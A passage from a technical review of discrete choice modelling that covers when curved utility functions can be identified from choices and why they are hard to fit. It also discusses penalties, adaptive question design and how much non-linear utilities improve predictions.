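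The estimated utility curve depends on the assumed noise. Suppose people choose levels 1, 2 and 3 of an attribute over level 0 in 73.1, 88.1 and 95.3 percent of cases. With Gumbel noise, the utilities are 1, 2 and 3, which form a straight line. With normal noise, scaled so that level 1 again has a utility of 1, they are 1, 1.91 and 2.71, which form a slightly bent curve. Comparisons with a single baseline can't distinguish these two models, because for any increasing noise curve there is a utility function that reproduces the choice rates exactly. Comparing level 3 with level 1 can distinguish them, because the Gumbel model predicts that 88 percent choose level 3, while the normal model predicts 85 percent.

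### When the noise distribution is unknown

Extra comparisons can even replace knowledge of the noise. Suppose the analyst assumes only that

P(x, y) = σ(V(x) − V(y)),

where P(x, y) is again the probability of choosing x when offered x and y, and σ is some increasing curve, the same for every pair. If two pairs have the same choice probability, they must then have the same utility difference, whatever σ is.

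Suppose the traveller chooses a 20-minute trip over a 30-minute one 80 percent of the time, at equal fares. The analyst then looks for the trip that loses to the 30-minute one equally often, and finds that it takes 45 minutes. The trip that loses to the 45-minute one equally often takes 67.5 minutes. These four trips are equally spaced in utility, so utility is logarithmic at these points. To halve the first utility step, the analyst looks for the trip that loses to the 20-minute one as often as it beats the 30-minute one, which takes about 24.5 minutes.

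If the options allow these steps to continue in both directions and become ever finer, the choices fix utility up to a positive affine change, meaning that any other utility that fits has the form a + bV with b > 0. The choices also fix σ over the range of differences that the options cover, because each share now corresponds to a known number of steps. A finite list of options usually gives only bounds on the spacing.

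### Why two levels cannot show a curve

Many surveys use only two levels of an attribute. If every trip takes either 20 or 40 minutes, the choices reveal only the difference in utility between those two times, and a curve of any shape can match it. The utilities below are measured relative to the 20-minute trip.

| Utility of time | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 80 minutes | Share choosing 40 minutes over 80 |
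|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.05 × t | −1 | −0.50 | −3 | 88% |
| −1.44 × ln t | −1 | −0.58 | −2 | 73% |
| −t² / 1,200 | −1 | −0.42 | −5 | 98% |

The three utilities fit a survey with two travel times and two fares equally well, even with a million respondents, but their predictions for longer trips differ widely. The survey could still detect an interaction between time and fare, because its four combinations give three independent utility differences, enough to estimate a slope for each attribute and a coefficient on their product.

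With three levels of an attribute, an analyst can tell whether utility is non-linear but not which formula describes the curve, because a quadratic and a Box-Cox curve can both pass through three points of decreasing utility. Choosing between them requires at least a fourth level.

The linear context logit, in which each weight varies with the average attributes of the choice set, has a similar requirement. According to *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice* (2020), its parameters are identifiable only if the data include d + 1 choice sets with affinely independent averages, where d is the number of attributes. For one attribute, this means at least two choice sets with different averages. If the attribute has only two levels and every choice is between two options, the only informative pair contains both levels, so the average never changes and the parameters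 cannot be identified. For pairs, as we saw, a weight that varies with the average is equivalent to a squared term, so the squared term has the same limitation.

### Linear tastes that look curved

More levels don't help if the analyst compares them all with one baseline and overlooks differences between people. Suppose everyone's utility is linear in an attribute x, with a weight of 0.2 for half the population and 2 for the other half. The noise is Gumbel, and each person compares some level of x with a baseline at 0.

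| x | Share choosing x, weight 0.2 | Share choosing x, weight 2 | Whole population | Utility from a single logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 88.1% | 71.5% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 59.9% | 98.2% | 79.0% | 1.33 |
| 4 | 69.0% | 99.97% | 84.5% | 1.69 |

The last column is the logarithm of the population's odds. At x = 1, it is ln(0.715 / 0.285) = 0.92. If the fitted utility were linear, it would rise to 1.84 at x = 2 and 3.69 at x = 4. It looks strongly concave, although no individual's utility is concave. At x = 2, nearly everyone with the larger weight already chooses x, so any further increase can only win over people who care little about it. The slope of the fitted utility starts at 1.1, the average weight, and drops to 0.17 at x = 4, which is less than anyone's weight.

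The error appears when people choose between 4 and 2. Since everyone's utility is linear, these options differ in utility by as much as 2 and 0 do, so the true share choosing 4 is again 0.79. The fitted utilities differ by only 0.37, so the single logit predicts 0.59. When people choose among 0, 2 and 4, the true shares are 10.6, 16.7 and 72.7 percent, but the single logit predicts 9.8, 36.9 and 53.3 percent.

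What went wrong is the assumed noise distribution. In pairs that differ only in x, the share choosing the higher level depends only on the difference d between the levels:

σ(d) = ½ / (1 + exp(−0.2d)) + ½ / (1 + exp(−2d)).

For these pairs, the mixed population behaves like a uniform one with a linear utility and an unusual noise distribution. An analyst who looked for equal steps without assuming Gumbel noise would find that 4 is chosen over 2 as often as 2 is chosen over 0, and would correctly conclude that 0, 2 and 4 are equally spaced in utility.

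Repeated choices can also help distinguish a mixed population from a uniform one. If the noise in each choice is independent, 66 percent of the mixed population choose x = 2 over the baseline on both of two occasions, compared with 62 percent of a uniform population with the same average share. But habit could also make people repeat their choices, so repetition alone doesn't prove that tastes differ.

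Larger choice sets are more informative than pairs when two groups may value the options in any way. *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020) counts the equations available to an analyst who knows the group sizes. With three options there are six unknowns, the attractiveness of each option to each group. The three pairs provide three equations, and fixing the unit of attractiveness in each group provides two more, one too few in total. Offering all three options together adds two more equations. A unique solution here requires enough equations, but having enough doesn't guarantee one.

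### Curvature or changing noise

The method of equal steps assumes that the noise is the same for every pair. Suppose instead that the traveller's utility is linear in time but her noise is proportional to the average length of the two trips. The ratio of the difference to the average is then 10/25 for trips of 20 and 30 minutes and 15/37.5 for trips of 30 and 45 minutes, both equal to 0.4. Her choices therefore produce the series 20, 30, 45 and 67.5, as they would if her utility were logarithmic and her noise constant.

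Data on fares can distinguish the two explanations. Larger noise on long trips weakens the effects of both time and fare, so the traveller would still pay the same for each minute saved. If utility is logarithmic in time, she would pay less for each minute saved on long trips.

Risk aversion is similarly hard to separate from noise. In the power utility model of Andersen and colleagues, a person with exponent r compares expected utilities, and a parameter s sets the size of the noise. Suppose the person chooses 5 dollars for certain over an even chance of 15 dollars 60 percent of the time. An exponent of 0.47 with s = 0.85 gives this share, but so does an exponent of 0.30, which means more risk aversion, with s = 1.22. Repeating this one choice therefore cannot identify both r and s, no matter how many times it is repeated.

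A second gamble can distinguish the two pairs of values. If the certain payment is 3 dollars, the first pair predicts that the person takes it in 47 percent of choices, and the second predicts 55 percent. The payment at which choices split evenly gives the clearest evidence, because the noise level doesn't affect it. This payment is 3.43 dollars for the first exponent and 1.49 dollars for the second.

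An analyst who ignores noise can find risk aversion in someone who has none. Suppose every question offers a choice between a safe payment and a gamble with a higher average payout. A person who always prefers the higher average, but answers at random a fifth of the time, will take the safe payment in 10 percent of questions. All of these mistakes look like risk aversion, because taking the safe payment is the only mistake this person can make.

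Loss aversion has the same problem. Suppose 27 percent of people accept an even chance of winning or losing 10 euros. This could mean that losses count twice as much as gains, or that they count three times as much and choices are twice as noisy. The analyst can distinguish the two cases by keeping the loss at 10 euros and raising the prize until half of people accept, which happens at 20 euros in the first case and 30 in the second.

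Even then, a prize of 20 euros may not show loss aversion. People would require the same prize if they simply disliked gambling as much as paying a fee of 5 euros to take part. Doubling the possible loss distinguishes the two explanations. Half the people would then accept at a prize of 40 euros if losses count double, but at 30 euros if they only dislike gambling.

### A linear part and a network with the same inputs

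The L-MNL model adds a neural network to a linear utility, and earlier we saw that its two parts must not share variables. If both contain travel time t, then for any number c,

βt + r(t) = (β + c)t + (r(t) − ct).

A weight of −0.05 on t with a network that contributes nothing gives the same utility as a weight of −0.02 with a network that contributes −0.03t. Choice data can therefore identify the sum of the two terms but not the weight, because the network can offset any change in it.

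Sifringer and colleagues showed the consequences on artificial choices between two options. The true utility was

V = −p + 0.5a + 0.5b + qc,

and the linear part of the L-MNL contained p, a and b, leaving q and c to the network. In 100 repetitions, they fitted each model to 1,000 choices and tested it on 200 more. The middle columns of the table give the average error as a percentage of the true value.

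| Model | Weight on p | Weight on a | Ratio of the two | Log-likelihood on new choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True formula | 6.4% | 14.4% | 10.8% | −94 |
| Linear logit | 26.7% | 26.7% | 15.5% | −123 |
| L-MNL, separate inputs | 7.1% | 15.2% | 11.3% | −97 |
| Linear part and network, all inputs shared | 60% | 74% | 460% | −108 |

The model with shared inputs predicted new choices much better than the linear logit, but its weights were much less accurate. Good predictions are therefore no evidence that the linear part of such a model is meaningful. The linear logit left out the product qc, which then acted like extra noise and shrank the weights on p and a by similar amounts, so their ratio remained fairly accurate.

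Giving the two parts different variables may not be enough. Sifringer and colleagues found a similar bias in the L-MNL when variables in one part were strongly correlated with those in the other. *A Neural-embedded Choice Model* (2020) also criticizes the division of variables between the parts as arbitrary.

Statisticians have another solution, which lets the network and the linear part share inputs. They remove from the network's output whatever a linear function of those inputs could explain, and leave that to the linear part. *Semi-Structured Distributional Regression* (2020) proves that this orthogonalization makes the linear part identifiable. In *deepregression* (2021), it recovers a true slope of 2 from 1,000 artificial observations, even though the network receives the same variable. Without orthogonalization, the linear part can disappear, as it did in an example in *A Functional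 Extension of Semi-Structured Networks* (2024).

*OrthoReg* (2026), a paper on models of dynamical systems, points out that penalizing large network outputs limits the size of the network's contribution but does not prevent the network from relearning what the structured part of the model should explain.

Orthogonalization gives a unique slope, but if the true effect is curved, that slope depends on the sample. Suppose a traveller's utility is −2 ln t. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of −0.069 per minute for trips of 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and −0.020 for trips of 80, 100 and 120 minutes. Two surveys of people with this same utility function could therefore yield very different weights on time, each a correct average for the trips surveyed.

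### What the nonparametric theorems assume

In *Nonparametric identification and estimation of polychotomous choice models* (1993), Matzkin proved that choices can identify utility functions without assuming a formula for either the utility or the noise. Otero (2016) restates one of the paper's theorems in *Nonparametric identification of static multinomial choice models*. The theorem requires utilities to be continuous and the noise to be independent of the attributes, with a continuous and strictly increasing distribution. For some kind of person, the analyst must also know the utility of one alternative in advance, and that utility must range over all real numbers while the utilities of the other alternatives stay at zero.

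The analyst can recover the noise distribution from how choice shares change as the known utility varies, then use that distribution to infer the unknown utilities from other choice shares.

Otero argues that the published proof has a gap. With three alternatives, the probability of choosing the first depends on how much its utility differs from the second's and from the third's. If the second and third utilities are fixed at zero, these two differences are always equal, so varying the first utility traces the noise distribution only along a diagonal line. Otero's modified theorem therefore also requires the other utilities to range over all real numbers. The working paper is unrefereed, but this objection is easy to check. Both versions require the analyst to know one utility function beforehand, which is a strong assumption when the goal is to learn the shape of utility.

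*Nonparametric Identification of Multinomial Choice Demand Models with Heterogeneous Consumers* (Berry and Haile, 2009) deals with market data, in which products have qualities that the analyst doesn't observe. If better products cost more, people may seem to like high prices. The solution is an instrument, something that changes the price without changing the hidden quality, such as the cost of fuel for a bus company.

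For full identification, Berry and Haile also require a recorded measure for each product that varies very widely across consumers. For example, the distance from a patient's home to each hospital would have to vary enough to make any hospital almost certain to be chosen or almost certain not to be. With instruments and this "large support", the choices identify the joint distribution of utilities, even if no formula describes how tastes differ. With less variation, the choices can still identify demand, meaning the choice probabilities at given attributes and hidden qualities, which is enough to forecast the effect of a new price.

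Berry and Haile conclude that analysts can often treat the formulas they use as approximations for limited samples, rather than as assumptions the results ultimately depend on. This is reassuring when the data vary widely. But if a survey includes only two travel times, the formula determines everything the model predicts about a third.

Bhattacharya (2025), in *Integrability and identification in multinomial choice models*, avoids such extreme variation by using prices and incomes. Let aⱼ be the income a person has left after paying for alternative j. Its utility is hⱼ(aⱼ) plus noise, where each hⱼ is an unknown increasing function and the noise terms may be correlated in any way. Then for any two alternatives k and l,

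(∂Pₗ/∂aₖ) / (∂Pₖ/∂aₗ) = hₖ′(aₖ) / hₗ′(aₗ).

Some travellers are almost indifferent between the train and the bus. A small rise in the train's utility moves some of them from bus to train, and an equal rise in the bus's utility moves equally many the other way. So if a euro off the train fare moves 3 percent of travellers from bus to train, while a euro off the bus fare moves only 2 percent from train to bus, the train discount must add 1.5 times as much utility as the bus discount. The noise distribution scales both percentages by the same factor, so it cancels from the ratio.

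The formula also provides a test of linearity. If utility is linear in money, with the same slope for every alternative, the ratio is always 1. Bhattacharya proves that the ratio is 1 everywhere if and only if choice probabilities don't depend on income. The theorem also lists the conditions that choice probabilities must meet for a utility function of this form to exist, so the data can reject the model. But the probabilities in the formula describe what randomly chosen people would do if they had a given income. If richer travellers also differ in how much they like trains, comparing them with poorer travellers will mix that difference with the curvature of utility.

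Other theorems identify how utility functions vary across the population. In *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models*, Allen and Rehbeck keep each person's utility linear and identify the moments of the weights, such as their means and variances. Their result doesn't require large support or a formula for the noise, but the weights must be independent of the noise, and some attributes must affect only one alternative.

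Fox and Gandhi (2009), in *Identifying Heterogeneity in Economic Choice Models*, let each type of person have a utility function of a different shape. They assume a finite number of types, which the analyst need not know, and that each alternative has a special attribute that simply adds to its utility, such as a discount. Their proof uses situations in which only one type makes a particular choice. Suppose three types value an upgrade at 2, 5 and 9 euros. At a price of 7 euros only the last type buys it, so the share of buyers equals the share of that type. If two populations differ in their mix of types, their choices will differ in some situation of this kind. This means that people who have linear utilities with varied weights can be distinguished from people who all share one curved utility, provided the special attributes vary widely enough and are unrelated to people's types.

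### Why a network's function can be identifiable when its weights are not

These theorems concern functions, so they can apply even when the numbers inside a fitted model have no unique values. The small network described earlier contained the term

0.03 × max(0, minutes − 60) = 0.003 × max(0, 10 × minutes − 600).

The two sides of the equation have different weights but are equal for every trip. The units of a layer can also be reordered, so a layer of 25 units has about 10²⁵ equivalent orderings. *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (2023) accordingly defines identifiability only for the linear part of a model and says that the network itself is almost never unique. An analyst who fits the same network twice should compare the two utility curves and ignore the weights.

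DeepMNL uses one network for the whole utility and assumes Gumbel noise, so its utility function is identifiable in this sense. The logarithm of the odds between two alternatives equals the difference in their utilities, whatever weights produce it. The data identify only these differences, and only where they contain choices. Because the network also takes the person's characteristics as inputs, adding the same function of income to every alternative's utility would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A plot of utility against income is therefore meaningful only if it shows the difference between two alternatives, such as the train's utility minus the bus's.

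RUMnet averages logit probabilities over hidden types, so the odds of choosing one option over another no longer directly give the difference in their utilities. Aouad and Désir acknowledge that the model is not identifiable. They found a strong correlation between learned and true utilities, but the simulated population with hidden differences had linear utilities and only two groups. The correlation therefore doesn't show that RUMnet can separate curved utilities from differences between people.

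## Why are non-linear utilities harder to fit, and what helps?

Even when unlimited data would identify a curved utility, an analyst has to estimate it from a limited number of choices. Curvature can make the best-fitting parameters harder to find, because the log-likelihood may have several peaks. It can also make the estimates less reliable, because the analyst has to estimate more parameters from the same choices.

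### Why one peak is the rule for fixed terms

In the logit model, the log-probability of the chosen alternative i is

ln P(i) = Vᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ).

If utility is linear in the parameters, Vᵢ changes at a constant rate as the weights change, while the logarithm of the sum of exponentials is convex, meaning that it bends upward or stays straight. Subtracting this logarithm from Vᵢ therefore gives a concave log-probability, and the sum of the log-probabilities of all recorded choices is also concave. For two alternatives that differ by d on a single attribute, the second derivative of the log-probability with respect to the weight is −p(1 − p)d², which is never positive. Here p is the probability of choosing the first alternative.

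A hill-climbing search cannot get stuck on a lower peak of a concave surface, because the straight route from any point to the highest point never goes downhill. This also holds when utility includes a fixed curve, such as the logarithm of time, because utility is still linear in the parameters.

### How a free exponent or a network creates several peaks

Suppose 77 percent of 1,000 travellers choose an 18-minute trip over a 54-minute trip at the same fare. The analyst knows that utility is −2 × hours^λ and needs to estimate only λ. The utility difference is then 2 × (0.9^λ − 0.3^λ), which rises and then falls as λ increases. The log-likelihood therefore has two equal peaks of −539.3, at λ = 1 and λ = 4.8, and drops to −543.8 at λ = 2. If other choices raised one peak slightly above the other, a search that started near the lower peak would stop there.

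With a single exponent λ, the analyst can avoid this by trying a series of values for λ, fitting the weights for each, and keeping the value with the highest log-likelihood. Each fit is a concave problem. A neural network has too many parameters like λ for this search to work.

A network's log-likelihood is rarely concave, because reordering its units leaves its predictions unchanged. Suppose the best-fitting network has one unit that bends the utility of time at 30 minutes and another, otherwise identical, that bends it at 60. Swapping the two units' parameters gives an equally good fit. Halfway between these two settings, both units bend the utility at 45 minutes, so the curve has one bend instead of two and fits worse. If the log-likelihood were concave, the fit halfway would be at least as good as at the two settings.

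Starting values also matter because a rectified linear unit outputs zero below its breakpoint. If the breakpoint starts at 300 minutes and no trip takes that long, small changes to the unit's weights have no effect on the fit, so the search leaves them unchanged.

The usual remedy is to run the search from many random starting points and keep the best result. This is slow in dynamic choice models, where people consider how today's choice affects their later options. With a non-linear utility, traditional methods must solve again for the value of those options at every step of the search. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) instead solves a batch of such problems in advance and reuses the solutions for every starting point. Its method took only 7.7 times as long to run from 1,000 starting points as from one.

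Estimating the noise can also give the log-likelihood several peaks, even with a linear utility. When Huch and Keane estimated the correlations between normally distributed noise terms, their search had to accept small decreases in the log-likelihood to escape local peaks.

### When the likelihood is nearly flat

Even when the log-likelihood has a single peak, it can be so flat that different utility shapes fit the data almost equally well. Suppose travellers' utility for a trip of t minutes is −2 ln t, and they choose between trips of 50, 60 and 70 minutes at equal fares, with each pair offered equally often. The logarithm is almost straight over this range, so the analyst would need about 31,000 choices to expect the logarithmic model's log-likelihood to be two units higher than that of the best linear model. With trips of 20, 60 and 100 minutes, about 130 choices would be enough. Widening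 the range of an attribute can therefore be much cheaper than recruiting more people.

Near-flatness can also come from parameters that compensate for each other. In one of their models, Huch and Keane found that shifting variance between two parts of the noise barely changed the fit. They removed the problem by fixing one more parameter than identification theory required.

### More parameters than answers

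The number of parameters grows quickly once attributes can interact. These are the counts for ten attributes:

| Utility | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Linear | 10 |
| Additive, with a squared term for each attribute | 20 |
| Full quadratic | 65 |
| All terms up to third order | 285 |
| Network with one layer of 25 units | 300 |

The full quadratic has 65 terms (10 linear, 10 squares and 45 products). One person can answer far fewer questions than the larger models have parameters. When Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) simulated a questioning method in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, they stopped at 30 questions per customer to reflect practical limits.

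Suppose someone answers 30 paired comparisons by tossing a coin. Unless some questions nearly repeat others, the full quadratic utility can always reproduce all 30 answers, because it has more coefficients than there are answers. The linear utility can do so only about 3 percent of the time. The quadratic's perfect fit is overfitting, since the answers reflect no preference and the fitted utility cannot predict the next toss.

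### The trade-off between bias and variance

A simple model's estimates can be wrong on average (bias), while a flexible model's estimates may be right on average but vary greatly from one sample to the next (variance). Suppose utility falls by 0.6 when a trip lengthens from 20 to 40 minutes, and by another 0.4 from 40 to 60. An analyst has n choices between the 20- and 40-minute trips and n between the 40- and 60-minute trips, and wants to estimate the first drop.

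A model with a separate coefficient for each step has no appreciable bias in large samples, and its variance is about 4/n. A linear model averages the two steps, so its estimate is centred on 0.5 instead of 0.6, but it uses twice as many choices and has a variance of only about 2/n. The typical error is the square root of the squared bias plus the variance:

| Choices per pair | Linear | Separate steps |
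|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

With 30 answers in total, the linear model gives the better estimate even though its shape is wrong. With enough data, the flexible model becomes more accurate, because its variance keeps shrinking while the linear model's bias stays the same.

### Penalties on the coefficients

A penalty lets the analyst keep a flexible formula while discouraging extreme coefficients. The commonest version, ridge regression, maximizes

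L − (κ/2) Σₖ βₖ²,

where L is the log-likelihood and κ sets the strength of the penalty. This is equivalent to finding the peak of a posterior when each coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/κ. Subtracting the penalty keeps a concave log-likelihood concave.

For example, suppose a traveller takes the faster of two trips on all five occasions, and the trips differ by one unit of time. Without a penalty, a larger weight on time always fits better, so the estimate grows without limit. With the penalty set to κ = 1, the estimated weight is 1.18 and the model predicts that she takes the faster trip 76 percent of the time.

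The lasso penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients instead of their squares and sets many coefficients to exactly zero. This suits a full quadratic if the analyst expects only a few of the 45 products to matter.

Both penalties depend on the units of measurement. A weight per hour is 60 times as large as a weight per minute, so it receives a much larger penalty. Analysts therefore put the attributes on a common scale first. They can also leave the linear terms unpenalized, so that a strong penalty reduces the model to a linear one instead of removing the attributes. These choices affect estimates of willingness to pay, because shrinking the weight on price more than the others makes every attribute look more valuable in money.

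### Constraints on the shape

An analyst may know something about the shape of the curve without knowing its formula. Suppose utility is piecewise linear in time, and let sₖ be the loss per minute on stretch k. If extra minutes never help but matter less and less, then

s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ s₃ ≥ … ≥ 0.

These inequalities are linear, so there is still only one peak to find. Wei and colleagues cite a method by Chen and Liu (2026) that imposes such constraints while estimating a curve from answers that contain errors.

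In the earlier example, with 15 choices per pair, random error makes the second step look larger than the first about 40 percent of the time. When this happens, the constraint sets the two steps equal, which gives a straight line. This removes an error that would otherwise take more data to remove. But if each extra minute really did matter more than the last, the constraint would hide this no matter how much data the analyst had.

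### Fewer interactions, more people

An additive utility has far fewer parameters because it leaves out interactions. If each of ten attributes has five curved terms, an additive utility has 50 coefficients. A utility with a coefficient for every combination of terms, one from each attribute, would have 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million. Oğuz and Bray give this exponential growth as a reason to use neural networks, which can represent some complicated patterns with far fewer parameters. An analyst who expects only a few interactions can instead add products of the interacting terms to the additive model.

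When each person answers few questions, a hierarchical model such as mixed logit can pool information across people, because it estimates the distribution of their weights from everyone's choices. If the population's weights are normally distributed, a person's estimate is approximately

(τ² × own estimate + s² × population mean) / (τ² + s²),

where τ is the standard deviation of the weights in the population and s is the standard error of the person's own estimate. Suppose a traveller's own answers suggest a weight of −0.12 per minute, with a standard error of 0.04, and the population has a mean of −0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02. Her pooled estimate is −0.064, much closer to the population mean because her own answers are so noisy.

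Pooling assumes that the population distribution has roughly the right form. If a small group dislikes travel far more than everyone else, a normal distribution will pull the estimates for that group too close to the mean. The log-likelihood of a hierarchical model also need not be concave, even when each person's utility is linear in the parameters.

### Testing on choices left out of the fit

Cross-validation helps the analyst decide how strong a penalty to use or how many terms to include. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts. For each setting, they fit the model to four parts and compute the log-likelihood of the fifth, repeating this until every part has been held out once. They then keep the setting with the highest total log-likelihood.

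The split should match the intended use. If the model will forecast the choices of new people, all of one person's choices should go into the same part. Otherwise, a flexible model can do well by recognizing individuals' habits. No split within one survey can test predictions for trips longer than any in that survey.

### Choosing questions as the answers arrive

Many questions in a fixed questionnaire may have answers that the analyst could have guessed. Adaptive methods instead choose each question based on the previous answers. Wei and colleagues apply their adaptive method, the coordinate-wise polyhedral method, to linear utilities with several attributes and to curved utilities of a single attribute, such as money.

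For money, they set utility to 0 at the smallest prize and 1 at the largest, with straight segments between fixed breakpoints. With breakpoints at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the unknowns are the rises in utility over the four segments. These sum to 1, so only three are free, and the possible values form a three-dimensional region with flat faces (a polyhedron). Each question asks the person to choose between two lotteries. Expected utility is linear in the rises, so each answer excludes everything on one side of a plane. The method proceeds in rounds:

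1. Find the smallest ball that contains the remaining region.
2. Take three planes through the centre of the ball, all at right angles to one another.
3. For each plane, construct two lotteries that would be equally good if the true rises lay on that plane, ask which one the person prefers, and discard the excluded side.
4. Stop if the new enclosing ball is small enough, and otherwise start another round.

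An older polyhedral method, by Toubia and colleagues, also cuts the region roughly in half with each question, but its successive cuts can be nearly parallel and leave the region long in another direction. Cuts at right angles prevent this. For N segments, a round takes N − 1 questions and multiplies the ball's radius by at most

√((N − 2) / (N − 1)).

With four segments, 30 questions are enough for ten rounds, which reduce the radius to at most 13 percent of its original value. With ten segments, they are enough for only three rounds, which reduce it to at most 84 percent. Wei and colleagues note that these are worst-case bounds and that the method may converge much faster. In a test with three segments, they saw no significant difference between the two methods after 12 questions.

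The questions can be hard to answer. In one example, the first lottery offers a 75.1 percent chance of 0.5, and the second offers a 24.6 percent chance of 1.5 and a 0.3 percent chance of 2.5. Choosing the second shows, almost exactly, that utility rises more from 1 to 2 than from 0 to 1, but many people would struggle to compare the two lotteries.

For smooth curves, Wei and colleagues add a breakpoint in the middle of the widest segment after each set of rounds. They also restrict the prizes to the current breakpoints, because a straight-line approximation can predict the wrong choice when a prize falls between them. Suppose a person's utility is 1 − (x − 1)² and the breakpoints are 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The person prefers 0.3 for certain (utility 0.51) to a lottery over 0.1 and 0.5 (expected utility 0.498). The straight-line approximation gives 0.3 a utility of only 0.47, so it predicts the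 opposite choice. Using the person's answer would therefore exclude the correct approximation.

In a simulation with prizes from 0 to 4, this version needed 54 or 80 questions, depending on the initial breakpoints, to reduce the average gap between the true curve and the worst remaining candidate to about 0.02. Both are well above the 30-question budget.

The guarantees also assume that people never make mistakes. If each answer has a 95 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all 30 are correct is 21 percent, and a single mistake can permanently exclude the true curve. Questions that divide the region evenly may be close calls, which people are most likely to get wrong. Bayesian methods avoid permanent exclusion by making curves that conflict with an answer less probable instead of impossible.

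### Replacing a slow calculation with a trained network

Some models are hard to fit because each step of the search takes a long time. For Gaussian processes, Benavoli and Azzimonti report that computing time grows with the cube of the amount of data, so ten times as much data takes a thousand times as long. With established approximations, computing time can grow only in proportion to the data.

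The probit model with correlated noise is slow to fit because the standard GHK simulator approximates its choice probabilities with repeated random draws at every step of the search. Huch and Keane avoid this by training networks in advance to approximate the probabilities, an approach called amortized inference. They trained each network on 400,000 artificial choice situations, with a million simulated choices in each. They designed the networks so that the arbitrary choice of zero and unit for utility never affects the probabilities. They also trained the networks to match the slopes of the log-probabilities, which the search uses to determine its next step.

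Training the network on a laptop took 2.8 hours for three alternatives and 14 hours for ten. The table compares the trained network with the GHK simulator on ten alternatives with unrestricted correlations. Coverage is the share of 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value.

| Choices | Method | Typical error | Coverage | Seconds per fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Trained network | 0.342 | 94% | 2.2 |
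| 1,000 | GHK, 50 draws | 0.363 | 53% | 13.2 |
| 1,000 | GHK, 250 draws | 0.351 | 91% | 14.6 |
| 100,000 | Trained network | 0.082 | 93% | 143.7 |
| 100,000 | GHK, 50 draws | 0.085 | 90% | 80.6 |
| 100,000 | GHK, 250 draws | 0.081 | 93% | 348.3 |

The network was about as accurate as the simulator with 250 draws and much faster. With 100,000 choices, the simulator with 50 draws was faster than the network but slightly less accurate. At that size, an analyst would need to run about 250 fits before the time saved over the 250-draw simulator equalled the 14 hours spent training the network. Others could reuse the network without retraining it.

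These tests used a linear utility with two attributes. The same network works with a non-linear utility, but it only speeds up each step of the search and does not remove any extra peaks that the non-linear formula creates.

### Reporting the curve and its willingness to pay

A plot describes a curved utility better than a table of coefficients. It should show utility relative to a stated reference level, cover only the range in the data, and mark where the observations lie. For a neural network, the analyst can plot together the curves fitted from several starting points. Large differences between equally good fits show that the data do not determine the shape.

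Willingness to pay needs its own curve and its own measure of uncertainty. Suppose the fitted utility is

V = −0.08t + 0.0004t² − 0.2 × euros,

where t is travel time in minutes. A saved minute is then worth (0.08 − 0.0008t) / 0.2 euros. Suppose the two time coefficients have standard errors of 0.01 and 0.0001 and a correlation of −0.95, and treat the weight on price as known.

| Trip length | Value of a saved minute | 95% interval |
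|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 32 cents | 26 to 38 cents |
| 60 minutes | 16 cents | 12 to 20 cents |
| 95 minutes | 2 cents | −8 to 12 cents |

Errors in the two coefficients partly cancel, so ignoring their correlation would make the interval for the 60-minute trip nearly four times as wide.

In practice, the weight on price is also uncertain. The analyst can draw many sets of coefficients from their estimated joint distribution, compute willingness to pay for each set, and report the middle 95 percent of the results. If some draws put the price weight close to zero, willingness to pay can become very large or change sign, and a wide interval is then correct. With penalties or shape constraints, the usual standard errors may not apply. A common alternative is to refit the model to repeated random samples of people, drawn with replacement, keeping each person's choices together. This measures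 how much the estimates vary but doesn't remove the bias that a penalty or a wrong constraint introduces.

All these intervals assume that the chosen curve is correct. If the analyst tried several curves and kept the best, the intervals are too narrow unless each refit repeats that selection. Reporting willingness to pay under each curve that fits about equally well shows how much the estimate depends on the curve.

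## How much better do non-linear utilities predict choices?

A utility function that fits recorded choices better may still predict new ones worse, so researchers fit each function to part of the data and test it on the rest. They usually report two measures. Accuracy is the share of choices in which the person took the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. Log loss is the average negative log-likelihood per choice, so lower is better. Guessing between two options with equal probability gives an accuracy of 50 percent and a log loss of 0.693.

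In most studies of individuals, curvature improves accuracy by at most a percentage point or two. When each person has answered fewer than a hundred questions, it often makes predictions worse. Larger gains appear in big travel and hotel data sets, but most of these gains seem to come from something other than curved attributes.

### One curve per person

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) fitted two logit models to each person separately, one with a linear utility and one that also had a squared term for every feature. They scored both by five-fold cross-validation on four sets of paired comparisons: which patient should get a kidney, which recipient should get donated food (412 Food Rescue), which group of characters to save in a trolley problem (Moral Machine), and which of two language model responses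 is better (Community Alignment).

| Data set | People | Comparisons per person | Log loss, linear → quadratic | Accuracy, linear → quadratic | People for whom the quadratic was better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 77 | 480 | 0.285 → 0.263 | 87.8% → 89.1% | 56 |
| 412 Food Rescue | 19 | 45 | 0.447 → 0.542 | 79.5% → 77.6% | 3 |
| Moral Machine | 200 | 69 | 1.005 → 2.024 | 60.1% → 58.6% | 1 |
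| Community Alignment | 2,387 | 57 | 0.512 → 0.544 | 74.5% → 77.3% | 1,079 |

The quadratic model did better on both measures only in the kidney data, where people had answered the most questions. In the Moral Machine data, each fit used about 55 answers to estimate 20 weights for the linear model and 40 for the quadratic. Adding all 190 products of two different features instead of the squares gave a log loss of 1.976, almost as bad as the quadratic model's.

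Even the linear model's log loss of 1.005 is worse than a coin flip's, although it picked the right group 60 percent of the time, so its predicted probabilities must have been far too extreme. Wojtowicz and colleagues used the same ridge penalty throughout, and a stronger one would probably have improved both models and narrowed the gap between them. The result is good evidence that a quadratic model overfits at this penalty, but weaker evidence that people's utilities in these tasks are linear.

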